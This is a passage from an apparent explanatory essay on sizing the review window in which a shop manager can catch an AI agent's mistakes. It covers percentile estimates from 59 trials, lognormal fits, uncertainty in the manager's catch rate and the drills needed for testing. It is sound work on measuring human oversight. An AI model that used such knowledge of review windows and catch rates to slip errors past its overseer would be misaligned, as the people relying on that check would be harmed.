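The slowest of 59 responses is a cautious estimate of the 95th percentile, and Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that it tends to be substantially too high. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) calculates that it exceeds even the 98th percentile with a probability of 0.7. When the manager is busy with other work, that means a 70 percent chance of setting the window above 70 minutes when 43 would be enough. Using the second-slowest response makes the estimate less variable but requires 93 trials.

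Fitting a lognormal curve needs fewer trials, but it assumes the tail is lognormal too. When Pérot and colleagues fitted one to data from 38 drums, the middle of the data looked lognormal, but a statistical test rejected the fit, and they put little confidence in the resulting 95th percentile. Nearby percentiles are also hard to tell apart in small samples. In a simulation in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2018), estimates of the 90th and 95th percentiles overlapped heavily in samples of fewer than about 100.

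Estimating $r$, the chance that the manager recognises a mistake, also takes trials. If the manager recognises 41 of 59 planted mistakes, the estimate is about 70 percent, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 81 percent. From that uncertainty alone, the one-hour window's success rate could be anywhere from 40 to 56 percent.

A team needs 177 trials, 59 for each of the three states of presence. A single shop running one drill a week would take more than three years, and by then the agent and the manager's habits would both have changed. A company that sells the agent to thousands of shops could run one drill in each of 177 shops in a week, but the result would describe its customers as a group, not this manager. The shop can also run fewer drills if the agent keeps waiting whenever the manager is away. The length of her absences then no longer affects whether a mistake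 goes out, so the shop only needs to test the other two states.
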